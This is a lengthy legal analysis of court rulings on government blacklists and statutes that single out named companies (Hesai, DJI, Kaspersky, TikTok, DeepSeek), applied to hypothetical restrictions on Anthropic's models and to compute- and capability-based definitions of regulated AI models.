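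The Pentagon does not need extensive evidence for a designation, as long as the evidence supports its claims. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, disputed a finding that it received government help through a programme with military links. The Pentagon had relied on a news article reporting that a planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that such centres enjoy subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any of these benefits. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Bradley Garcia (2026) held for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon could reasonably infer from the article that DJI had received them.

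Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of a car's surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024 on a single ground, affiliation with a Chinese ministry. Hesai sued in May, and that summer the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon would drop the listing because government lawyers thought they would lose, according to WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. The Pentagon dropped the listing in October but immediately listed Hesai again on four grounds.

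In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the new listing. One of the four grounds was sufficient. Hesai had built or planned development centres in two industrial zones that Chinese documents described as promoting cooperation between civilian and military industry. The statute counts a company as a "military-civil fusion contributor" merely for residing in such a zone.

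Friedman also required the Pentagon to show that Hesai contributed "to the Chinese defense industrial base", a phrase in the statute that the Pentagon argued added nothing. He found enough evidence of a contribution, including an article that suggested a link between Hesai and a state-owned group founded to supply electronics to the military. According to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), the Pentagon added that article to the record only after Hesai asked for judgment, and blamed the delay on an administrative error.

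### Notice before designation

On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit reversed Friedman's decision without reviewing any of this evidence. Garcia (2026) wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon had violated due process because it made a final decision without first showing Hesai the unclassified material it planned to use and letting Hesai respond.

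For its due process claim, Hesai first had to show a protected interest, and it relied on the stigma-plus doctrine. The Pentagon did not dispute the damage to Hesai's reputation, but denied that Hesai had lost a legal right, because the company had not named a contract it wanted but could not get. Garcia replied that losing the right to compete was enough. Four days earlier, he had rejected DJI's due process claim because its lawyers did not make this argument. They argued only that the label had largely shut DJI out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI still led the market.

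The notice rule comes from the court's earlier decisions on foreign terrorist organisations. The government may withhold classified material, and it may act before giving notice if it shows a specific need to do so. The Pentagon said that a company with advance notice might hide its ties to the Chinese state, such as by moving assets into new companies. This concern is reasonable in general, and courts have let officials seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have sailed it away. But Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list for months, so it already had a reason to hide any such ties. The Pentagon did not explain what further warning would have changed.

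The Pentagon also argued that the error was harmless because Hesai had not said what new evidence it would have offered. Garcia answered that a company cannot tailor its reply to evidence it has not seen, and that the October decision had added new grounds. He wrote that when an agency skips a required procedure completely, any uncertainty about the effect counts against the agency. Five weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled that late notice to Anthropic was harmless. The two rulings are hard to reconcile, although Anthropic had by then seen the material, answered it and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

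Anthropic would have found it harder to use Hesai's argument against the June export order. That order did not bar Anthropic from government contracts, so the company would have had to argue that losing the freedom to serve foreign customers without a licence was a similar change in its legal status. The Commerce Department could also have given a specific reason for acting quickly, because a jailbreak of a public model can do harm while the developer prepares its reply. But Anthropic was best placed to fix the flaw, and telling it the details would have helped it do so.

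### Winning and staying on the list

Hesai won its appeal but remained on the list. Garcia told the district court to send the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the designation, a remedy called remand without vacatur. The agency must correct its mistake while the order stays in force.

Courts usually choose this remedy when cancelling the order would be too disruptive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited an environmental case in which cancelling an approval could have led to regional blackouts. In *Hesai*, Garcia followed the terrorism cases, where the court had left designations in place out of concern for foreign policy and national security. He did not weigh the disruption in detail.

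Garcia also had to consider the Pentagon's new list of June 2026, which named Hesai again. Because the Pentagon no longer depended on the old listing, keeping it mattered less to national security, but cancelling it would also have done little for Hesai. Garcia left the old listing in place, though he noted that the Pentagon might have repeated its failure to give notice with the new one.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the order in place while the agency reconsiders. An agency that failed to hear a company out may still have been right about it, and cancelling the order could let a dangerous supplier win contracts before the agency reaches the same decision properly. But this remedy also gives the agency less reason to follow the procedure in the first place. Hesai had been on the list for two and a half years when it won in court, and Garcia set no deadline for the new decision.

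DJI is in a similar position. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, leaving only the heading. The district court relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers, which *Chenery* forbids. The D.C. Circuit therefore sent that issue back to the district court, which may now uphold the listing after reading the classified version. *Litigator of the Week* (2026), a column reprinted by DJI's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, confirms that neither DJI nor Hesai has come off the list.

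Xiaomi and WuXi got more relief than Hesai because they showed that the Pentagon probably had no adequate basis for listing them, and that waiting for a final judgment would cause irreparable damage. Xiaomi's market value had fallen by about $10 billion, and customers were leaving both companies. Lin made the same distinction when she refused to leave the Claude designation in force, noting that Hesai had proved only a procedural error. The distinction matters for AI because, if a court finds only that an agency gave too little notice, the model may be obsolete before the agency has to lift the restriction.

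### The companies the Pentagon did not list

All four companies' cases involved comparisons with companies or institutions that the Pentagon had not listed, but only Hesai and DJI argued that the difference in treatment was itself unlawful.

| Challenger | Comparators | Purpose of the comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi | Other phone makers, and US technology companies with Chinese subsidiaries | To test the Pentagon's reasoning | Helped Xiaomi |
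| WuXi AppTec | The University of Michigan | To test the Pentagon's reasoning | Helped WuXi |
| Hesai | Volvo and other companies with sites in the same zones | To demand equal treatment | Failed |
| DJI | Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan | To demand equal treatment | Failed |

Friedman wrote in a footnote that having a site in one of the zones did not make Volvo similar enough to Hesai, because the Pentagon also had to find that a company contributed to China's defense industry.

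Garcia went further in DJI's case, reading the like-cases rule as applying when an agency has decided several similar cases and treated one worse, as when the Securities and Exchange Commission approved two bitcoin products and rejected a third. There was no evidence that the Pentagon had ever considered listing Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan. Under DJI's argument, officials would have had to start by "scouring the earth" for every similar company, then investigate each one and explain every difference.

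This weakens the argument that Anthropic could have made about GPT-5.5 if the June order had been open to ordinary review. The Commerce Department could say it had acted on a report about Fable 5 and had not yet considered OpenAI's model. Anthropic could reply that only a handful of developers make models this capable, so comparing them would not require a wide search. An official also told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which suggests that someone had made the comparison. But a drawback of Garcia's approach is that an agency would have more to explain if it tested every rival model than if it tested none.

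The comparisons that helped Xiaomi and WuXi do not have this problem, because they do not depend on what the agency knew about anyone else. Contreras worried that if investing in 5G and AI were enough, the Pentagon could list almost any Chinese technology company, and even American ones with Chinese subsidiaries. In WuXi's case, according to the Pentagon's source, the University of Michigan had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same Chinese universities. Boasberg observed that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too. Both judges used these comparisons to show that the evidence did not support the conclusion about the listed company, and neither asked why the Pentagon had not listed the others.

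A developer that challenges an order against one model should therefore start with the agency's evidence about that model. If the agency relies on a jailbreak report, the developer can ask whether the report describes the model accurately and whether its findings show the danger that the statute covers. If older and weaker rival models produce the same results, those results are poor evidence that the restricted model is unusually dangerous, whether or not the agency considered restricting the others. But if the agency has sound evidence of a danger specific to the restricted model, *DJI* suggests that a court will not overturn the order merely because officials have not yet examined its rivals.

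## Laws and bans that name one product

Xiaomi and WuXi won because judges checked the Pentagon's claims against its own sources. When Congress names a company in a statute, judges do not make that check, because the APA does not apply to Congress. Congress also need not explain why it left a competitor alone. The company usually has no right to a hearing either, because courts treat the legislative process as all the process it is due. A law may even deal with a single case. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that identified a lawsuit by its docket number and let the plaintiffs, victims of terrorism, collect certain frozen Iranian assets. According to the journal article *Bank Markazi and the Undervaluation of Legislative Generality*, the Court called the assumption that legislation must be generally applicable "flawed".

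The company therefore has to rely on the Constitution, and mostly on the First Amendment and the ban on bills of attainder.

### How courts tell a punishment from a burden

The English Parliament used bills of attainder to sentence named people to death without a trial. American courts soon read the US Constitution's ban on these bills to cover lesser penalties, such as banishment and confiscation, and later some employment bans. After the Civil War, the Supreme Court struck down laws that kept Confederate sympathisers from working as priests or lawyers. In 1946 it struck down a law that stopped the salaries of three federal employees whom Congress considered subversive. But it let New York bar convicted felons from practising medicine, because that law protected patients.

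To decide whether a law that names a party also punishes it, courts use three tests:

- **Functional:** whether the law, given the type and severity of its burdens, can reasonably be said to serve a purpose other than punishment.
- **Historical:** whether the burden resembles those that legislatures have traditionally used as punishments.
- **Motivational:** whether the legislative record shows that Congress intended to punish.

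The D.C. Circuit gives the functional test the most weight. This test is stricter than the one for a class-of-one claim, because Congress must actually have had the purpose claimed for the law, but Congress need not choose the least burdensome measure. Judges become suspicious when a law goes much further than its purpose requires, or when it burdens only one of several similar parties. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that barred one father, who had been accused of abusing his daughter, from visiting her without her consent. The court could not explain such a narrow law except as a punishment.

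Companies have occasionally won challenges to laws that single them out. In 2002 the Second Circuit struck down a New York law that barred the electricity company Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the costs of an outage at its nuclear plant.

### Kaspersky's antivirus software

Kaspersky Lab is a cybersecurity company based in Moscow. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to start removing its products within 90 days. An official told Congress the reasons were that some Kaspersky executives had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help, and that antivirus software has broad access to the computers it protects. DHS gave Kaspersky about two months to respond before making a final decision. During that process, Congress passed section 1634 of the annual defense act,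 which banned all federal use of Kaspersky hardware, software and services from October 2018.

Kaspersky sued over both the DHS order and the statute, section 1634. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge David Tatel held for the D.C. Circuit that the company lacked standing to bring its APA challenge to the order, because section 1634 covered more products and more agencies, so cancelling the order would not have helped. A developer with a strong APA case against an agency could lose it the same way if Congress enacts the restriction while the case is pending.

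The attainder claim also failed. The government conceded that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the only question was whether the law punished the company. Tatel found that Congress had an obvious protective purpose and pursued it in a fairly ordinary way. Only the government had to stop using the software, and everyone else could still buy it.

Kaspersky suggested several milder options, such as an expiry date, a ban that would end if the company left Russia, or ordinary debarment from federal contracts. Tatel replied that each option would either protect federal computers less well or hardly reduce the burden. Debarment, for example, would have left agencies' existing copies on their machines.

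In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) stressed that DHS officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had helped anyone breach a government system. Tatel answered that Congress may act on a serious risk before any harm occurs. He used the hearings only as evidence of what Congress had been told, not of whether it was true. This gives Congress a large advantage over an agency. The Pentagon lost to WuXi because it had misread a percentage in a document, but if Congress had made the same mistake in a statute, WuXi would have had to show that the mistake revealed an intent to punish.

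Kaspersky's other main objection was that Congress had left similar companies alone. It proposed a general law against buying from any cybersecurity company that gave information to Russian intelligence, did business in Russia, had servers there or used Russian networks. Tatel answered that Kaspersky had not identified any other product that was as vulnerable to Russian exploitation, and that Congress could reasonably think Kaspersky's ties to Russia were different "in degree and kind". He added that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first, and that its order for a general review of how agencies remove suspect products suggested "triage, not punishment".

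The second answer resembles the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about jet skis in *Personal Watercraft*. The first is more favourable to a developer, because it implies that evidence of an equally dangerous product on the government's computers, which Kaspersky did not have, would count in the company's favour.

On the historical test, Kaspersky argued that Congress had branded it disloyal, as earlier legislatures had branded Confederates and communists. Tatel thought such a brand mattered much less for a corporation, because its reputation is a commercial asset and it can't suffer emotionally or be shunned by neighbours. He left open whether Congress could brand a company severely enough to punish it. He also assumed, without deciding, that the clause protects companies, because the government had not argued otherwise.

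Kaspersky's only evidence of motive was a few public statements by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had proposed the ban, and those statements were about security. Even openly hostile remarks by one senator would not have been enough to prove Congress's motive without other evidence. Hegseth's posts about Anthropic hurt the government's case much more because he had made the decision himself.

### Nixon's papers and the "legitimate class of one"

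Tatel relied on the Supreme Court's *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). When Richard Nixon resigned as president, he left about 42 million pages of documents and 880 tape recordings, according to the summary that precedes the opinion. He signed an agreement under which the government would store the material but eventually destroy the tapes. Congress then passed a law ordering officials to take custody of his material and nobody else's.

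In *Nixon*, the Supreme Court held that the former president was "a legitimate class of one". The papers of other recent presidents were already in presidential libraries, so only his needed immediate attention. Congress had also set up a commission to study what to do with the papers of future officials. The Court wrote that the attainder clause was not meant to be a "variant of the equal protection doctrine", so Congress can burden one party without burdening every other party it might plausibly have included.

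In both cases, when Congress passed the law, it had a reason that applied to one party and a plan to study the wider problem. A statute against one AI model could meet the same standard if that model was clearly ahead of all others in a dangerous ability. But rivals might catch up within months, and under *Nixon* courts look at the facts "at the time of the Act's passage", so the restriction could outlast the lead that justified it. An expiry date would make such a law easier to defend. The D.C. Circuit counted one in the government's favour when it upheld a four-year limit on the Bell telephone companies' electronic publishing.

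### TikTok and the law with two tracks

The US government tried to restrict TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, first through executive action and then through legislation. In 2020 federal courts blocked President Trump's prohibitions on dealings with ByteDance, including a ban on downloads, because the prohibitions went beyond the emergency statute he had used. In 2024 Congress passed a new statute to restrict the app, so the emergency statute's limits no longer mattered.

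The 2024 Act makes it illegal to distribute, maintain or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States. Congress named apps operated by ByteDance or TikTok in the Act itself. The president can add another app if it has more than a million monthly users, lets users create, share and view content, and belongs to a company that a foreign adversary controls. The president must first find that the app is a significant threat to national security, give public notice and report to Congress. In either case, the company has 270 days before the ban takes effect and can avoid it by selling the app to an owner free of the adversary's control.

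TikTok objected that Congress had written one set of rules for it and another for everyone else, without making any findings about the danger. The company raised speech, attainder, equal protection and property claims, and the Act sent them all directly to the D.C. Circuit, according to the Congressional Research Service. Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2024) rejected them all. On equal protection, he wrote that "merely singling a company out" is lawful if it serves a proper government interest, according to the Notice & Comment blog. He also noted that TikTok had negotiated with the executive branch for a long time and that Congress had considered its case individually. On attainder, he wrote that the Act was closer to a limit on a line of business than to a historical punishment.

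The Supreme Court told the parties to concentrate on the First Amendment, so it did not review those other rulings. It heard the case on 10 January 2025 and decided it a week later, two days before the ban was due to start. All nine justices upheld the Act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). In an unsigned opinion, the Court assumed without deciding that forcing the sale of a company restricts speech. Justice Sotomayor would have held that it plainly does.

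A law that targets speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The D.C. Circuit had assumed that this test applied to the TikTok law and upheld it anyway. The Supreme Court applied the less demanding test of intermediate scrutiny, because the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans had nothing to do with what anyone posted. The justices also noted that TikTok could not escape the law by changing its speech.

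Laws that single out one speaker often get strict scrutiny, because naming the speaker can be a way to suppress the message. The Supreme Court did not apply it to the TikTok law because it found that TikTok had "special characteristics" that justified different treatment. The app collected a great deal of sensitive data from a huge number of people, and China could use its control over TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to obtain that data. TikTok replied that other apps collected just as much and that Congress had exempted sites for product and travel reviews. The justices answered that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. They deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, though they cited no proof that China had done so.

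The government also feared that China might secretly alter what Americans saw on TikTok, a reason much more closely tied to the content of speech. The Court did not decide whether that reason was acceptable because it found that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone. Justice Gorsuch wrote, "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion,'" and was glad the Court had not endorsed the government's concern about manipulation.

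The justices stressed "the inherent narrowness" of their decision. They wrote that collecting data is common and that a law against any other speaker would need its own analysis. They relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

The law's effect depended heavily on the president. *Supreme Court Update* (2025), by the law firm Wiggin, reports that TikTok went offline in the United States after the ruling and came back almost immediately. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the Act allows only one extension of up to 90 days, and only when a sale is making progress.

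### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers its models through its own app and as downloads that anyone can run. American officials have so far restricted DeepSeek mainly on government equipment. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly banned it from department devices, according to Global Trade Alert. The Reuters story *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, reprinted by KSL, reports that the Navy and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia had taken similar steps. In December 2025 Congress restricted DeepSeek's use in intelligence agencies' national security systems.

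The broadest ban so far, a DHS order dated 24 July, became public in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them, along with other companies' products built on its models. An agency with a compelling reason can ask for an exception. DHS acted under the same 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, but through a separate procedure in which an interagency council first recommends the exclusion. DHS has also used this procedure against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, as the law firm Wiley reports in *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*.

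DHS gave reasons similar to those that had persuaded Congress to act against Kaspersky. DeepSeek's servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the intelligence services extensive access to private companies' systems. Prompts typed into its app could therefore reveal sensitive information about Americans or government programmes. DHS also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and warned that the models themselves "may contain malware".

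If Congress had enacted this ban, it would almost certainly be lawful under *Kaspersky*. Because DHS issued it, DeepSeek could ask the D.C. Circuit to examine the reasons. The company would have little chance against the ban on its own app, since the evidence about servers and vulnerabilities is specific enough. The ban on other companies' products is easier to challenge, because an American contractor can run a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own computers without sending any prompts to China, so most of the stated reasons do not apply. The model could still contain hidden malware, but so could any model that an agency downloads. DHS would probably still win if it had considered this, because agencies cannot easily check how every contractor has installed a model, and the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument for a complete break with Anthropic.

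The government has treated other Chinese models unevenly. In September 2026 three federal security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models through large-scale distillation, but the DHS order covers only DeepSeek and does not mention distillation. Under *Chenery*, government lawyers could not add that accusation later to defend the order. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under a July procurement memo, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers must treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for every purpose except one statutory provision while its lawsuit is pending. As of June, the Commerce Department had not put DeepSeek on its trade blacklists, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a news report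 reposted on a blog. Blacklisting would have limited what Americans could sell to DeepSeek, not whether they could use its models.

DeepSeek could point out that the other Chinese developers are subject to the same laws. That comparison would help somewhat in a case against DHS, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling on DJI suggests that an agency need not investigate every similar company before acting against one. It would help very little against an act of Congress, unless DeepSeek could show that another developer posed an equal danger and that Congress had some reason to punish DeepSeek in particular.

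### Government computers and everyone else's

None of these bans stops people from using DeepSeek at home. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, reported that private computers and personal use were unaffected. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader law against importing any AI technology from China. Lawyers warned that it might make downloading DeepSeek a crime.

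Whose use the government restricts often matters more than which product it names.

| Measure | Who named the product | Whose use it restricts | Result in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaspersky ban, 2017 | Congress | The federal government's | Upheld |
| TikTok order, 2020 | The president | Everyone's | Blocked |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Congress | Everyone's | Upheld, since TikTok could be sold |
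| DeepSeek order, 2026 | DHS | Civilian agencies' | No ruling reported |

State bans on TikTok show the same contrast between limits on government systems and limits on the public. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld a ban on using TikTok on state-owned devices and networks, even for public university professors who wanted to study the app. Two weeks earlier, a federal judge in Montana had blocked a state law that banned TikTok for everyone.

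Congress could defend a ban on public use of DeepSeek's own app with much the same data argument it used for TikTok, though the argument would be somewhat weaker because the Supreme Court relied on TikTok's huge number of users as well as on China's control. The data argument would not support a ban on running DeepSeek's models on American computers. If legislators instead objected to the models' answers, for example because they repeat Chinese government positions, they would be restricting content and would face the question that the justices left open in *TikTok*.

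The president might also try to use the second track of the 2024 Act against DeepSeek, but DeepSeek does not fit it well. That track covers apps on which users share content with one another, and most people use a chatbot to talk to the model rather than to each other.

### Protections for American developers

Foreign organisations abroad, like foreign citizens abroad, have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *TikTok*. TikTok's American subsidiary and users could still bring a speech claim, and so could American companies and users who rely on DeepSeek. A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States may also lack the constitutional right to notice, although the 2018 supply chain law gives any company that the council names a chance to respond. The attainder clause may distinguish less between foreign and American companies. One of the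 two Kaspersky companies that sued was British, and Tatel did not treat its claim differently.

An American developer's biggest advantage is that the government cannot point to a foreign owner. Foreign control was the main reason the courts accepted special treatment for Kaspersky and TikTok. A law banning public use of Fable 5 would need a different justification, and the most obvious candidate is Mythos 5's lead in cyber capabilities. The law would also need to offer a way to avoid the ban, comparable to the sale of TikTok. If Anthropic could lift the ban only by making Fable 5 refuse more requests, it would have to change the model's answers, whereas TikTok could not escape its ban by changing its content. If courts treat the model's answers as speech, that difference would be an argument for strict scrutiny. The government could reply, as in the encryption cases, that it cared only about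 what the code can do.

A law that only stopped federal agencies from using Claude would be much easier to defend. Anthropic would have better evidence than Kaspersky had, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. But Congress could say that it wanted software without Anthropic's usage restrictions, and *Kaspersky* allows it to buy from another company. Anthropic would also lose most of the claims that succeeded before Judge Lin, because Congress does not have to follow the procedures in section 3252 or give notice. Congress's motives are harder to challenge than Hegseth's, and in *TikTok* the justices were "especially wary of parsing Congress's motives" for a law with broad support from both parties. Anthropic could probably win only if the statute openly condemned the company or reached far beyond government contracts.

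### Whether the attainder clause covers executive orders

The president and his officials imposed all the 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, so the attainder clause probably did not apply to any of them. In *United States v. Lovett*, the 1946 case about federal salaries, the Supreme Court described bills of attainder as "legislative acts, no matter what their form". The clause is also in the part of the Constitution that limits Congress, and a companion clause limits the states. Most lower courts that have considered the question have held that the clause does not cover executive agencies' actions.

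There is a respectable argument that the ban on bills of attainder also applies to the executive branch. In 1951 the Supreme Court considered a list of supposedly disloyal organisations that the attorney general had drawn up without hearing from them. Justice Black thought the list had the main features of a bill of attainder. He doubted that the framers had forbidden Congress to condemn people without a trial while leaving the president free to do it. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court has not adopted his view since.

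Under the majority view, the government can sometimes avoid the Bill of Attainder Clause if Congress grants the president a general power and the president chooses the company to restrict, as in the second track of the TikTok law. The company then loses its attainder claim but can still argue that the president exceeded the statute, denied it a fair hearing or retaliated against its speech. Anthropic used the last two arguments to defeat Trump's order to stop using Claude.

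## Existing and proposed ways to define a class of AI models

A government can avoid singling out one developer by writing a rule for every model with a certain feature. Most legislators and regulators have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model, because developers can count it. In June 2026 the Trump administration instead chose a model's skill at cyberattacks, which is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. Members of Congress and OpenAI's leaders proposed other criteria that autumn.

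| Class | Criterion | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Diffusion Rule, entry 4E091 | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Export Control Reform Act | Not enforced, but not formally repealed as of mid-2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | State statute | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | State statute | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
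| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | EU regulation | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability above a classified level | The president's general authority | Voluntary, with the level unpublished |
| Export category 0Y521 | Technical parameters, not yet chosen | Export regulations | A law firm's suggestion |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Bill in Congress | Not enacted |
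| Perplexity limits | How well a model predicts text, with no agreed number | Agreement between developers | Proposed |

### The 10²⁶ line and the AI Diffusion Rule

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. For a language model, engineers estimate this number as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations each parameter takes part in when the model predicts a token, plus about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations.

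President Biden brought that figure into federal policy in October 2023, when he ordered developers of models above it to report their safety tests. He set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A week earlier, the Commerce Department had used the same figure in the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also put the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" under export control, with their own entry, 4E091, on the Department's list of controlled items. The entry applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whoever made them. It excluded models with published weights, and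 closed models less powerful than the best of those.

Under that last exemption, a closed model would drop out of the class once an open model overtook it, without any official having to act. In 2026 the exemption would have depended largely on Chinese companies, which make the best open models.

The rule also had a procedural advantage over the June order against Anthropic, which had no interagency review. The law firm Gibson Dunn described the rule as "the product of a broad interagency process" in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

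Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler told his enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of non-enforcement.

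Mayer Brown is right. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in its 2026 mid-year update that the Department still had not removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the question in *B-337935* after Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and the Department had not sent the instruction.

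In June 2026 the Commerce Department still had a general control on model weights, entry 4E091, in its regulations, but it wrote to one developer instead of using it. The Harvard essay treats a list-based control as unlikely because the rule was gone, but this gives the press release too much weight. Still, the Department would have had to abandon its public position to enforce the entry, which would not have covered people who used Fable 5 remotely, since they never receive its weights.

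### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

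New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and amendments after its passage brought its other terms close to California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered smaller models distilled from one above the threshold at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and has a different legal effect. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. A developer that considers its model an exception has to make that argument itself. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

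None of these laws stops a developer from releasing a model or serving foreigners. A definition that is accurate enough for a reporting duty may be much too crude for a ban, because mistakes under a ban do more harm. If a state law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, but the same mistake in an export control may lose the developer its foreign customers.

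### What compute measures and misses

The best argument for defining a class of models by training compute is that developers know roughly whether a model will be covered before they train it. In their part of *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (2025), Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI advised a California working group to use compute as an initial filter. They wrote that compute correlates strongly with advanced capabilities, except in some specialised models, and that a compute threshold is difficult to evade. Companies may disagree about exactly what to count, but most models are far enough above or below the threshold that the disagreement wouldn't change whether they are covered.

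Compute is only an input, however, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from it. Better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Distillation can give a model trained with little compute much of the skill of one trained with far more. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it work on each question for longer, which doesn't add to its training compute. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss some dangerous models and keep covering large, older models after experience has shown them to be safe.

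Compute thresholds fit even less well when the concern is hacking. A threshold would not separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, because the two differ mainly in their safeguards. It would also treat a model that excels at finding vulnerabilities the same as an equally large one that can barely program. However, it would probably have put Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 under the same rule, which the June order did not do.

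Arnold and Bernardo wrote that regular updating is perhaps the most important part of an AI policy. They criticised SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed, for including almost no way to update its definitions. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year, but only legislators can make them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and member governments.

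An agency with broad discretion could change a threshold faster, but companies would find it harder to plan, and officials might extend the rule to products that legislators did not intend to cover. Arnold and Bernardo would limit this discretion with scheduled reviews, public input and a clause stating the law's purpose. The clause might confine updates to the most advanced models in at least one field, or to those that substantially increase a named risk.

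They also recommended pairing compute with capability tests. A combined rule might require a hacking test for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a licence only for models that showed they could hack. Small developers would know in advance that the rule did not apply to them. The rule would still miss a small model with unusual hacking skills unless officials could add models below the threshold, as they can in the EU.

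### A classified capability threshold

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. It directs officials to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the process to work more like an intelligence function than a public rulemaking.

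Trump cited no particular statute, only his authority under the Constitution and federal law. He did not need much legal power, because developers' cooperation under the order is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it just because the NSA had put its model in the covered class.

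A capability test has an advantage over a compute count because it measures something close to the harm. If a small company found a way to train an expert hacking model with much less compute, the NSA's tests could identify the model. Arnold and Bernardo also considered capability evaluations better indicators of risk than compute, though harder to define and carry out.

A model usually scores higher with more time, suitable software tools and testers who know how to use it. Safeguards affect the score even more, since Fable 5 would presumably score well below Mythos 5 if its classifiers blocked the test questions. A rule would have to specify whether officials test the model as customers receive it, after an attempted jailbreak, or with its safeguards removed. Each choice is defensible, but the government and Anthropic failed to address each other's arguments in June partly because they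 had made different choices.

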